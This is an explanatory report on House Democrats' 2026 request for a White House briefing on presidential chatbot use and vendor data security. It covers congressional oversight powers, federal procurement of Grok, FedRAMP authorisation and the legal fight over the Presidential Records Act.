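# House Democrats' request for a White House briefing on AI vendors and data security, October to December 2026

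## Who asked for the briefing, and what a minority party can demand

On October 28, 2026, House Democrats Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California wrote to President Donald Trump about his use of AI chatbots. News reports that month had described Trump spending hours with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025, and asking how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. In their letter, posted online by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), they asked whether Trump had been taking advice from Grok and told him that the law requires the White House to preserve any official exchanges with chatbots. They also requested a closed-door briefing. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (AFP, in The Korea Times, 2026) reported that its subjects included Trump's own use of AI, security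 safeguards and outside companies' access to the conversations. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) gave the deadline as 5 p.m. on November 11.

A chatbot takes a typed or spoken question (the prompt) and returns an answer (the output). The vendors are the companies that supply these systems: xAI for Grok, OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, and Google for Gemini. Raskin and Garcia named all four chatbots and Perplexity. Their letter also covered the prompts of Trump's staff and advisers anywhere in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices that advise and support the President. The EOP includes the White House Office, where the President's closest aides work, and the much larger budget office.

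### The two lawmakers and their committees

Garcia and Raskin were the ranking members of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Committee on the Judiciary, respectively, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' October 29 press release, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump's* (2026). A ranking member is the most senior member of the minority party on a committee. Republicans held the House majority, so they chaired both committees.

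Most of the letter's subject matter belongs to the Oversight Committee. House Rule X gives that committee jurisdiction over the management of government operations, "including Federal procurement", and over "public information and records", as quoted in the federal appeals court opinion *Maloney v. Murphy* (Millett, 2020). That covers vendor contracts, and also chat logs if the lawmakers are right that the law treats them as records. The Judiciary Committee deals with the courts, civil liberties and constitutional amendments, and oversees the Justice Department. It is less closely connected to the letter, mainly through the Justice Department's lawyers, who advise the President on what the records law requires.

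Raskin and Garcia had already sent Trump a similar request in October 2025. They asked for an itemised list of documents about his claims for payment from the Justice Department, including the names and titles of the officials who would decide on the money (Raskin and Garcia, 2025). CBS News' *2 top House Democrats ask for records on Trump's request* put the sum at $230 million and noted that House Democrats had no subpoena power to make the administration comply.

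That was still true a year later, but on October 28 the midterm elections were six days away. Cortellessa noted that Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House.

### From a letter to a subpoena

Congress has several ways to get information out of the executive branch, and they differ mainly in what happens when the answer is no.

Any member can write a letter, but it has no legal force. At a briefing, officials explain themselves and take questions, usually in private and not under oath. They attend voluntarily unless a committee can compel them. A document request seeks written records. It is no more binding than any other letter, but it makes evasion easier to see because each numbered item is either answered or not. The October 2025 letter was a document request. A year later, the two lawmakers sought a briefing, which demands less of the White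 House and may produce no documents.

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. House rules give subpoena power to the standing committees, which may delegate it to their chairs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). In practice, a subpoena needs either a willing chair or a majority of the committee.

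If the recipient still refuses, the House can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the matter for criminal prosecution. But the prosecutors work for the Justice Department, and therefore for the President, so this is a weak threat against an official who is following the President's instructions. The House can also authorise a lawsuit, but that is slow. In January 2025 the House had to renew the Judiciary chair's authority to continue suits from the previous Congress over subpoenas to Merrick Garland, the attorney general under President Biden, and to two Justice Department tax investigators.

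The President may resist even a valid subpoena by invoking executive privilege, a claimed right to withhold certain confidential communications from Congress and the courts. Its defenders usually argue that advisers will not speak frankly if they expect Congress to read what they said. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised the privilege but held that it was not absolute, and ordered President Nixon to surrender the White House tapes to a criminal court. Presidents and Congress mostly settle their disputes over privilege by bargaining. It is hard to say how the privilege would apply to a prompt that a President typed into a commercial chatbot, because it developed to protect advice from people and the vendor may hold a second copy of the conversation.

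### Why a ranking member's letter binds no one

The first Trump administration set out its view of such letters in *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The executive branch treats OLC's legal opinions as binding. Curtis Gannon, then OLC's acting head, wrote this one for the White House counsel.

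Gannon argues that a ranking member who writes to an agency is not conducting oversight and can claim nothing beyond "voluntary cooperation". The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress as a body, and the Supreme Court held in 1927 that each chamber may therefore gather the information it needs to legislate. The chambers delegate this investigative power to committees, which normally act through their chairs, but in Gannon's view they have not delegated it to ranking members.

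The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that when a committee chair asks for information, the executive branch has a constitutional duty to negotiate and try to meet the committee's needs, even before any subpoena. Lawyers call this accommodation. A ranking member's request creates no such duty. The office described a general policy of giving individual members only what was already public or what any citizen could get under the Freedom of Information Act.

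The sharpest objection came from Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He wrote to Trump in June 2017 that the opinion "completely misses the mark", and called its distinction between oversight and other inquiries "nonsense". Dave Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director of the House Oversight Committee, writes in *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority* (2026) that Grassley blocked Trump's nominee to run OLC until the White House softened its position. In July 2017 the White House director of legislative affairs promised "best efforts" to answer all members, regardless of party.

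Rapallo also criticizes the legal reasoning, arguing that a voluntary request from either a chair or a ranking member is unenforceable until a subpoena backs it. Any committee member may move to issue a subpoena, and the chair must serve it if the motion passes, so on this view the obstacle for a minority is finding the votes. Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, won such a vote over the chair's opposition, to obtain the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

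Rapallo is right about the procedure, but the claim that the White House threw the 2017 opinion "overboard" is harder to reconcile with what the Office of Legal Counsel wrote next. *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) is much warmer in tone, saying that agencies should give members' requests "due weight and sympathetic consideration" and often tell members more than the Freedom of Information Act requires. But it keeps the legal conclusion that an individual member's letter triggers no duty to accommodate. Agencies may decline when an answer would be burdensome, expose privileged material or delay replies to committees.

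The 2019 opinion also discusses congressional requests for presidential records, which may include the chatbot exchanges. The Presidential Records Act (PRA), the 1978 law that makes a President's official records public property, lets a congressional committee ask for records that are not yet public. During Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court confirmation, the ranking member of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the National Archives for White House records that the chairman had declined to request. OLC advised that only the chair can make a committee's PRA request, unless the committee has delegated that authority to someone else. If Trump's prompts are presidential records, as Raskin and Garcia maintain, neither of them could have used this provision to see one in October 2026.

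Courts have not been much more receptive to requests from individual members. Feinstein, in *Agencies' Responsibilities to Inform Congress*, cites a 1994 case in which a ranking member sued for agency documents. The court dismissed the suit because the member had failed to persuade colleagues to authorise the request. The dispute between OLC and its critics therefore matters less for the October 28 letter, because although they disagree about whether the White House owed Raskin and Garcia a good-faith reply, neither side holds that a court would have ordered one.

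### The seven member statute

One law seems to give a minority more than this. Under section 2954 of Title 5 of the US Code, which dates from 1928, an "Executive agency" must submit any information that the House Oversight Committee, or any seven of its members, requests on a matter within the committee's jurisdiction. Five members of the corresponding Senate committee can do the same. As Millett observed, the House committee had 21 members when Congress passed the law, eight of them from the minority, so the minority could reach seven without the majority's help.

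The main court fight over the statute concerned a Trump company's hotel in the Old Post Office in Washington. The company leased the building in 2013 from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies. The lease barred elected federal officials from sharing in its benefits, and Trump became an elected federal official when he took office as president. GSA at first answered a request under the statute with lease amendments, a budget estimate and monthly income statements, but it stopped cooperating after the inauguration. Representative Elijah Cummings, then Oversight's ranking member, and seven colleagues invoked section 2954 again in February 2017. GSA refused in July, in a one-page letter that repeated OLC's sentence about ranking members word for word and did not mention the statute.

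Seventeen committee members sued that November. According to the timeline in the Levin Center's *Rule of Seven Case*, a district judge dismissed the suit in August 2018 for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury of their own. An appeals panel reversed the dismissal 2–1 in December 2020. Millett, writing for the majority, compared the members to anyone refused a request under the Freedom of Information Act: being denied information the law promises is injury enough. The panel did not decide whether the members should win.

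The Supreme Court agreed in May 2023 to hear the case, but GSA, by then under the Biden administration, had handed over nearly all the documents, and the members dropped the suit in June. The dispute was moot and the appeals ruling lost its force, as Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule* recounts. It is still unsettled whether seven members can enforce the statute in court.

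In 2023, and again in 2025, House Republicans adopted an order requiring the Oversight chair to be one of the seven members making a request. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute contains no such condition. Just Security argues, convincingly, that one chamber cannot rewrite a law by adopting a rule, so an agency's duty to answer should be unchanged. Members who ignore the order still break House rules and risk discipline. Such orders lapse with the Congress that adopts them, so the current one ends in January 2027.

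The statute probably does not reach the White House offices that matter most here. Title 5 defines an "Executive agency" as an executive department, a government corporation or an independent establishment, and the White House Office does not fit easily into any of these categories. In *Haddon v. Walters* (1995), a discrimination suit by a White House chef, the same appeals court held that the President's household staff fell outside the definition. That ruling did not concern section 2954 or the President's advisers, but it gives the White House an obvious first defence. The statute clearly covers GSA and the Defense Department, so seven members could ask them what the government buys from AI vendors and on what terms, but could not easily use it to ask what Trump typed. Raskin and Garcia, who wrote as ranking members of two different committees, were well short of seven.

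### What such a letter can still do

Raskin and Garcia could not compel a briefing, so the letter's most immediate use was to give notice. They told the President in writing that they regarded prompts and outputs as government property, and they named the chatbots they had in mind. Any duty to keep the exchanges comes from the Presidential Records Act, not from the letter. But if logs later go missing, the letter will make it harder for a White House lawyer to argue that nobody had thought of a chat with Grok as a record.

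The letter also set a public deadline of November 11. If the White House did not reply by then, Democrats could cite its silence in a hearing or a report. OLC's 2017 opinion notes that answering such letters voluntarily gives an agency the chance to correct factual mistakes behind the request. This letter relied on press accounts of a private meeting, so if those accounts were wrong, the White House could easily have said so in a reply.

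A minority party has other tools that don't require a subpoena. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) lists whistleblowers and other non-public sources among the ways to gather information, and unofficial forums, minority reports and amicus briefs among the ways to use it. A letter can help with gathering information, because an aide who knows something can learn from it whom to call.

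The law firm King & Spalding told companies in *Where do we go from here* that Democrats were already sending letters to preview their investigations for the next Congress. It expected those investigations to turn quickly to the private sector whenever the administration withheld information. An AI vendor with White House prompts on its servers would be a natural place to look. If Democrats won the House, the October letter would not automatically become a committee demand. A new chair would have to send the request again, but could then issue a subpoena if the White House refused.

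## Grok in the federal government and Democrats' earlier requests, 2025 to September 2026

Democrats had been asking the administration about Grok for about eighteen months when Raskin and Garcia wrote to Trump. Federal use of Grok began informally in early 2025, before xAI had announced any government contract.

### DOGE and the first requests, spring 2025

The first reports concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Musk led at the start of Trump's second term. In February 2025 TechCrunch reported that a DOGE staffer, who also worked for Musk's rocket company SpaceX, had built an AI assistant for colleagues on xAI's Grok-2 model. The staffer hosted it on an outside website. It had gone offline by mid-April, according to FedScoop's *Dozens of lawmakers question DOGE’s use of AI*. Other press reports described DOGE staff feeding Education Department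 data and federal workers' emails about their week's work into AI systems. Not all of these reports involved xAI. GSAi, a chatbot for staff at GSA, the government's purchasing agency, ran on models from Anthropic and Meta.

On April 1, 2025, Representative Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico and 20 other Democrats, including Garcia, introduced House Resolution 286, a resolution of inquiry. Such a resolution is a formal House request for facts held by the President or a department head. A minority likes this device because it sets a deadline. The committee has 14 legislative days to act, after which members can move to bring the resolution to the House floor, according to a handout on the resolution by House Oversight Democrats (2025).

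*H. Res. 286* (2025) listed ten categories of documents, including records of every AI tool that DOGE had newly deployed at an agency, with its privacy assessment and security authorisation. The list also covered what federal data had gone into the tools, who had handled it, and what background checks those people had passed. The resolution would only have "requested" the documents, so it would not have had the force of a subpoena even if the House had adopted it.

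Before the committee met, Republicans added a sentence to an unrelated procedural measure so that no day from April 29 to September 30, 2025 counted as a legislative day for resolutions of inquiry. Don Wolfensberger wrote in a column excerpted by the Dreier Roundtable that members received the wording just before the vote to send the measure to the floor. A column in The Denver Gazette listed Stansbury's resolution among those the manoeuvre blocked. The Oversight Committee took up the resolution on April 30, but Open States' *HRES 286* lists that session as the last action and records no vote. The resolution produced no documents. It would probably have lost a vote anyway, since the committee's Republicans defeated a similar resolution on Musk's conflicts of interest by five votes, according to FedScoop.

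The April 30 agenda, in a House Oversight Committee memo (2025), also included a resolution about officials' use of Signal and other insecure messaging apps, and about compliance with records laws. Democrats were already pursuing both subjects of the October 2026 letter, AI vendors and record keeping, but separately.

Meanwhile 48 House Democrats had written on April 16 to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. Neither Raskin nor Garcia signed. In the letter, posted by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer (2025), they put eleven questions to Vought and asked for answers by April 25. The first was whether DOGE or the administration had used technology powered by xAI's models. Others read like a draft of the 2026 briefing request:

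- who had access to the information that officials submitted to AI models, and who oversaw that access;
- whether Grok had gone through a federal procurement process before anyone used it;
- how the administration would stop vendors from training their models on officials' prompts;
- whether anyone had shared non-public data with services that lacked approval from FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them.

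The 48 also wanted the administration to "immediately terminate" the use of unapproved AI systems (Nextgov, *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use*). No reply from Vought is publicly known. A full reply would have been useful in October 2026, because a question about "the Trump Administration" covers the White House as well as the agencies.

An unnamed source at GSA, which houses FedRAMP, told FedScoop that the lawmakers had conflated officials letting AI make government decisions with officials sending federal data to unauthorised outside systems. The source thought the second was the larger problem. The distinction is useful for the 2026 letter too, because a President could get bad advice from a secure chatbot or put a harmless question about Venezuela to an insecure one.

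### The Pentagon contract and the letter to GSA

Grok formally entered the federal government that summer. In early July 2025, FedScoop reported that GSA coders seemed to be testing Grok and that GSA had recently approved it as an option inside GSAi. Four days later, on July 14, xAI announced a service for government customers and a Defense Department contract. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the contract was worth up to $200 million, which is a ceiling and does not show how much the department has spent. xAI also said that it had joined the GSA schedule, a catalogue of suppliers that agencies can buy from on pre-negotiated terms, and that "every federal government department, agency, or office" could now use its products.

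The announcement came days after Grok had produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts. Later in July, Garcia, by then the Oversight Committee's ranking member, and his predecessor, Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts, wrote to GSA. They said agencies might be able to adopt Grok without the privacy and cybersecurity steps the law requires. According to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*, they asked for GSA's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, and for the full edit history of a public code page that had disappeared after the first news report. They also requested the names and financial disclosures of the GSA staff evaluating xAI's models.

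Vendor dealings and security controls both came up again in October 2026. Financial disclosures came up only in 2025, when the worry was that officials might steer business to Musk. No answer from GSA is publicly known. FedScoop pointed out that AI tools do not automatically have to go through FedRAMP, which weakens the lawmakers' case. An agency must authorise every system it runs, but FedRAMP applies only to cloud services.

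### Forty-two cents per agency

On September 25, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy Grok for $0.42. The 18-month offer covered Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, along with training and help from xAI's engineers. It was part of OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates one price for the whole government. Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov*, a reseller's page, lists March 14, 2027 as the offer's last day. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reported that OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT, and listed Meta, Anthropic and Google among the companies in GSA's push to speed up AI adoption.

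The administration's case for buying from all of them was mostly about access and price. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, said that "widespread access to advanced AI models" was essential to an efficient and accountable government. GSA argued that OneGov made buying simpler and saved taxpayers money, and described xAI as the last of the leading developers to join its range. A government with several suppliers can also compare their products and stop using any that perform poorly. That is a good argument for letting agencies try Grok alongside its rivals, but it doesn't show whether Grok was secure enough for any particular use.

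In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), a ProPublica reporter compares such low-price offers to the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the Biden administration after a series of cyberattacks, and warns that such deals are never really free. Nobody has said publicly what Grok will cost agencies after March 2027, by which time some may have built their work around it.

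GSA said the deal gave agencies "secure access", but it also described an "upgrade path" to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's security levels, so the 42-cent product evidently was not aligned with them. Being "aligned" with FedRAMP is also a weaker claim than being authorised, and xAI had no FedRAMP authorisation.

In August 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups led by Public Citizen asked Vought to bar Grok from government, arguing that its outputs violated Trump's July executive order against ideological bias in federal AI. GSA signed a deal with xAI weeks later. The groups wrote again in late October, as FedScoop's *The fight over Grok in government rages on* recounts. They cited Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who they said had confirmed that Grok's behaviour was what the order was meant to prevent. In February 2026 more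 than 30 groups sent a third letter, which called for Grok's suspension and removal.

As far as is known, OMB has not publicly answered any of the groups' three letters, and Grok remained in federal use. The groups wanted a ban and were mainly concerned with accuracy, neutrality and safety, so their letters overlap less with the October 2026 request than the lawmakers' letters do. Raskin and Garcia took up those concerns when they warned that a chatbot's designers could manipulate its advice, but their questions about contracts and access to data came from the congressional letters.

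### Adoption and the FedRAMP application

FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that by the spring of 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were using Grok to varying degrees, and that a national laboratory under the Energy Department was trying it for drafting documents and general research. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the three agencies were still using Grok in late October. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that ChatGPT and Claude were "way more prominent" than Grok among the federal technologists she spoke to.

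In April 2026 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) became xAI's sponsor for a FedRAMP High authorisation. The department told Fast Company it was "proud" to do so (*Agriculture Department plans to use Grok, despite growing concerns over the chatbot*, 2026), although officials elsewhere had hesitated because of Grok's record and failed safety reviews.

In the traditional version of FedRAMP, a vendor documents how its cloud service meets a long list of security controls, and an outside assessor tests whether it does. If the sponsoring agency reviews the results and accepts the remaining risk, it issues an authority to operate, and FedRAMP does its own review. Other agencies can then reuse the file instead of starting again. FedRAMP's levels (Low, Moderate and High) reflect how much harm a breach could do. The High level requires more than 400 controls, and the accounting firm Schellman estimates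 that the process can take a couple of years. By that estimate, xAI would finish in about 2028, well after the 42-cent offer ends.

xAI had not finished by late November 2026. An entry in the public marketplace of FedRAMP that matches its application in level, route and date, and is very probably xAI's, showed an agency authorisation "in process" since April 10 and no authorisations granted. Some competitors were further along, though at a lower level. OpenAI has a Moderate authorisation. In November Perplexity became the first company to complete a new, faster process called 20x at roughly the Moderate level, as Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported. FedRAMP had opened a fast track for AI chatbots in August 2025. To qualify, a vendor had to guarantee that what a model learned from a customer's data would stay with that customer unless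 the customer agreed otherwise, according to FedRAMP (2025). The first service on that list was ChatGPT.

Agencies that use Grok without a FedRAMP authorisation may still be following the rules, because they may have approved it themselves for a limited purpose or be running a pilot on harmless data. Outsiders cannot easily check whether either is the case. The sponsor, USDA, has a poor record of its own. In May 2026 its inspector general found that the department's technology office had not adequately carried out security authorisations or risk assessments for all of its AI uses, and blamed a process that prioritised adopting AI over securing it (USDA OIG, 2026).

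Even a completed FedRAMP authorisation would leave gaps. Dudley reports that the companies under review pay the supposedly independent assessors, and that DOGE targeted FedRAMP early on. The programme covers only unclassified information, so a High rating would not have cleared Grok for secret military plans. It also does not test whether a chatbot's answers are accurate or fair, which was the advocacy groups' main complaint.

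### What is known about the White House itself

Everything so far concerns agencies, except for DOGE, whose central office was formally part of the EOP. The Grok-2 assistant is therefore the earliest reported use of Grok close to the White House. But one staffer apparently built it without a contract, and no public evidence connects it to the President or White House Office aides.

The clearest official link to Grok is America.gov, a chatbot Trump launched on September 29, 2026, that answers the public's questions using about 29,000 government websites. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built it, and GSA runs it. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the site does not prominently identify the models behind it. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, told reporters that it used Grok and Gemini. *America.gov AI chatbot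 contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its part in a blog post.

So a White House team had worked with Grok a month before Raskin and Garcia wrote, but that is weak evidence about how the President's staff use AI. Members of the public type the questions into America.gov, and because GSA operates the site, the vendor contracts may well be GSA's.

No contract, licence or official account for Grok, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in the White House Office is publicly known. One for Grok could still exist. xAI offered its government service to every "office" as well as every agency, and a 42-cent purchase would be easy to miss in a budget. Aides could also have used personal accounts, which would require no government contract. Much of the information about agencies' use of AI comes from lists they publish, but no comparable list is known for the White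 House Office.

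## The rules on keeping presidential AI records before the letter

Raskin and Garcia's demand that the White House keep its chatbot exchanges depended on the Presidential Records Act. By the time they wrote, the Justice Department had declared the Act unconstitutional, a federal judge had ordered the President's staff to obey it anyway, and the government was appealing.

### What the Act requires

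Until the 1970s, Presidents treated their official papers as private property and took them home when they left office. Congress broke with that custom in 1974 to stop Richard Nixon from having the White House tapes destroyed. The Supreme Court rejected Nixon's challenge to that law in 1977, and a year later Congress passed the Presidential Records Act to cover future Presidents (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

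Judge John Bates, who heard the 2026 challenges in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the Act's main provisions in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Section 2202 of Title 44 makes presidential records the property of the United States. Section 2201 defines them as documentary materials, including electronic ones, that the President, the President's immediate staff, or advisers in the EOP create or receive while carrying out the President's official duties. The definition does not depend on whose device or account holds the material. Some parts of the EOP, such as the budget office, count as agencies and keep their records under the Federal Records Act instead.

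Section 2201 excludes personal records, which are purely private materials with no bearing on official duties, such as a private journal or campaign papers. The Act lets the White House split a document, so a chat about both golf and Venezuela could be part personal record and part presidential record.

Under section 2203, the President alone controls the records while in office, but must ensure that official "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are adequately documented and must preserve the resulting records. Because the list includes deliberations, the duty covers how a President reached a decision as well as the decision itself.

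A President may dispose of records only if they no longer have "administrative, historical, informational, or evidentiary value", and must first get the written views of the Archivist, the head of the National Archives (NARA). If the Archivist thinks the records may be of special interest to Congress, the Archivist notifies Congress and the President must wait at least 60 days. Congress cannot veto the disposal, but the delay gives members time to object or even pass a law.

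NARA takes custody of a President's records when the President leaves office. The public can generally request them five years later, but the President can hold back some categories, including foreign policy material and confidential advice, for up to twelve years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the public could not request a chat from December 2025 until January 2034, and perhaps not until 2041. This delay weakens the argument that a duty to keep chats would expose a President's thinking.

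### Does the messaging rule cover a chatbot?

Congress added section 2209 in 2014. It bars the President, the Vice President and their staff from using a non-official electronic messaging account to create or send a presidential record unless they copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days.

Section 2209 probably does not cover questions that a President types into a chatbot's own app, such as Grok's, on a personal account, though no court is known to have ruled on the point. The section defines electronic messages as email and other messaging systems "used for purposes of communicating between individuals", and a chatbot is not an individual in any ordinary sense. Congress was thinking of private email and text messages when it wrote the section, eight years before ChatGPT came out.

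The 20-day rule may still apply to chatbot material in at least two cases. If an aide texts a chatbot's answer to a colleague, the rule applies to that text because it is a message between individuals. The second case involves Grok, which is also available inside Musk's social network X, where users can send each other private messages. Section 2209 defines a messaging account as any account that sends electronic messages, so one could argue that it covers a presidential record created with Grok through a personal X account. A court might not accept such a literal reading.

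If section 2209 does not apply, the exchange can still be a presidential record, subject to the general duty to preserve such records. But the specific requirement to copy it to an official account by a deadline would not apply. Section 2203 leaves the method of preservation largely to the President, so a White House that lost a chat log could more easily argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

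### The Justice Department's opinion against the Act

On April 1, 2026, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed an opinion concluding that the whole Act is unconstitutional. The White House counsel, David Warrington, had asked for the opinion. It became public the next day, according to CBS News.

In *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Act is unconstitutional for two connected reasons. First, Gaiser finds that none of Congress's limited powers supports it. Congress can demand information to help it legislate, but he sees no valid legislative purpose in collecting every presidential paper for posterity. Congress can regulate agencies because it created them, but it did not create the presidency. It can attach conditions to money, but the Act gives direct orders. It can also help the other branches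 do their work, but Gaiser thinks the Act restricts the President. Second, he argues that the Act violates the separation of powers by enlarging Congress at the expense of an independent President, and that Congress could no more take the President's papers than the Chief Justice's.

Much of the opinion is a history of Presidents' control over their papers. In 1792, a House committee asked George Washington for papers about a military campaign. His cabinet agreed that he could decide what to release, and he sent Thomas Jefferson to negotiate a narrower request. Later Presidents refused many such requests. For most of this history, Presidents also kept their papers when they left office, and Congress sometimes paid large sums to buy them.

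The obvious obstacle was the Supreme Court's 1977 Nixon ruling. According to Bates's summary, Gaiser argues that the ruling concerned a narrower law and an emergency, and that if it can't be distinguished on those grounds, the Court got it wrong.

History is the strongest part of the argument against the Presidential Records Act, because Presidents owned their papers for almost two centuries. But Congress had not legislated during that time, which doesn't mean it lacked the power to. The Office of Legal Counsel itself told Congress in 1978 that the bill raised "no substantial separation of powers problems". Every President since Ronald Reagan had worked under the Act, including Trump in his first term. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* says that essentially no scholarly commentary had questioned it. Jonathan Shaub, in *A New Low?* (2026), called the opinion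 "shocking".

### The White House's new policy

Warrington sent new guidance to EOP staff on April 2. Most of it supports preserving records. Staff should preserve any material related to their duties, whatever its medium, and should use official email for work. They may not permanently delete emails or files from White House computers, or take records with them when they leave.

Warrington made an exception for text messages, telling staff to preserve them only when they were the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained unique information. He also encouraged staff to put any such information into an email or memo. Bates pointed out that almost no texts would then survive, because a text would no longer be unique once someone had written the memo. *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility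 and Ethics in Washington (CREW), also objected that individual staffers would decide what was too trivial to keep.

A rule that applies to records in any medium would seem to cover a chatbot log, but an aide could just as easily treat a chat like a text message and keep only a memo summarizing it. The memo might record Grok's prediction that Venezuelans would welcome an intervention but omit the wording of the question, which can strongly affect the answer.

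Thirteen Senate Democrats, led by Adam Schiff of California, wrote to Warrington on April 29. They feared that the President and his staff would use the opinion to destroy records unlawfully. Like Raskin and Garcia six months later, they asked for a briefing, theirs on records management. The White House did respond publicly to this letter. Spokesperson Abigail Jackson said it reflected "a fundamental misunderstanding" and that the new policy "makes it clear that important records will be preserved" (Bruggeman and Charalambous, 2026, *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy*). Jackson's answer leaves open who decides what is important. The Act protects much more than important records, and lets the President discard even worthless ones only after hearing from the Archivist.

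A separate letter to Gaiser on May 4, posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), argued that only the courts could "say what the law is". By then, two groups of plaintiffs had sued.

### The lawsuits and the injunction

The American Historical Association and American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued on April 6, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump White House Hit With Suit Over Preserving Official Records* (2026) reported. CREW and the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) filed a separate complaint on April 24. Bates heard the two cases together on May 13 and ruled a week later.

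The government argued that nobody had been harmed, since Warrington's guidance told staff to keep records anyway. Bates found three gaps between the guidance and the Act. The guidance allowed staff to discard work texts on personal phones, did not cover records that the President or Vice President created themselves, and did not provide for consulting the Archivist before disposal.

The gap in coverage of the President's own records matters most for chatbots. At the hearing, five months before the letter, the government's lawyer conceded that records Trump created on a personal device would typically have historical value, that the guidance did not cover them, and that White House systems would not save them automatically. The lawyer also could not promise that Trump would notify the Archivist before disposing of records.

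Bates held that the Act was probably constitutional on two grounds. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for federal property, which generally includes work that officials produce on the job. Congress may also pass laws to keep the executive branch honest and efficient. Because the Act applied only to future Presidents, it never took away anything that Trump already owned. Bates remarked that neither constitutional clause appears in the Justice Department's opinion. That is a little unfair on the second, since Gaiser considered whether Congress could legislate to help the other branches and rejected the idea. But the opinion's list of possible powers omits the property argument, which is probably the stronger of the two.

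Bates was also unpersuaded that record keeping burdens the President and discourages frank advice. The government had offered no evidence of how burdensome compliance was, and its own guidance required many of the same tasks. The argument about frankness is even weaker for advice from Grok, because the prospect of historians reading a chatbot's answers would not make them less frank. A President might still hesitate to ask it an embarrassing question.

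The judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case continues. It took effect on May 26 and required the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the President's advisers to comply with the Act, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). It also barred them from relying on the Justice Department's opinion or Warrington's guidance. The order did not apply to Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*.

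The government appealed, and Bates refused to suspend the order in the meantime. The plaintiffs filed their brief on August 19 (American Historical Association, 2026). Lawmakers, national security veterans and former Archivists supported them in three further briefs (American Oversight, *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court*, 2026). The appeals court heard argument on October 16, twelve days before Raskin and Garcia wrote. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that judges "hounded" the government's lawyer for some limit to the President's authority over his work documents. Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, also reported that the administration had a hard time. Tough questions are only a rough guide to how judges will vote, and no decision was publicly known by early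 December.

### How far courts can enforce the Act

Before 2026, courts had mostly declined to supervise how a President keeps records. *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991) began as a suit to stop the White House from erasing electronic messages at the end of the Reagan administration. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had given the President "virtually complete control" of presidential records during the President's term, and that private plaintiffs could not ask judges to review the President's record-keeping decisions.

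When the case came back in 1993, the same court ruled that judges may still review White House guidelines on what counts as a presidential record. Otherwise, a White House could label ordinary agency records as presidential to shield them from the Freedom of Information Act.

*CREW v. Trump* (2019) shows how limited court review of White House recordkeeping is. The plaintiffs said that White House staff were using apps that delete messages once read, and asked a court to order them to stop. Such an order requires a clear duty that leaves the official no discretion. The White House already had a written policy telling staff to preserve work messages, and the appeals court would not police whether they followed it. The court warned against "micromanaging" the President's daily operations. A suit over aides' failure to save their ChatGPT logs would probably fail for the same reason if the White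 House had a reasonable written policy.

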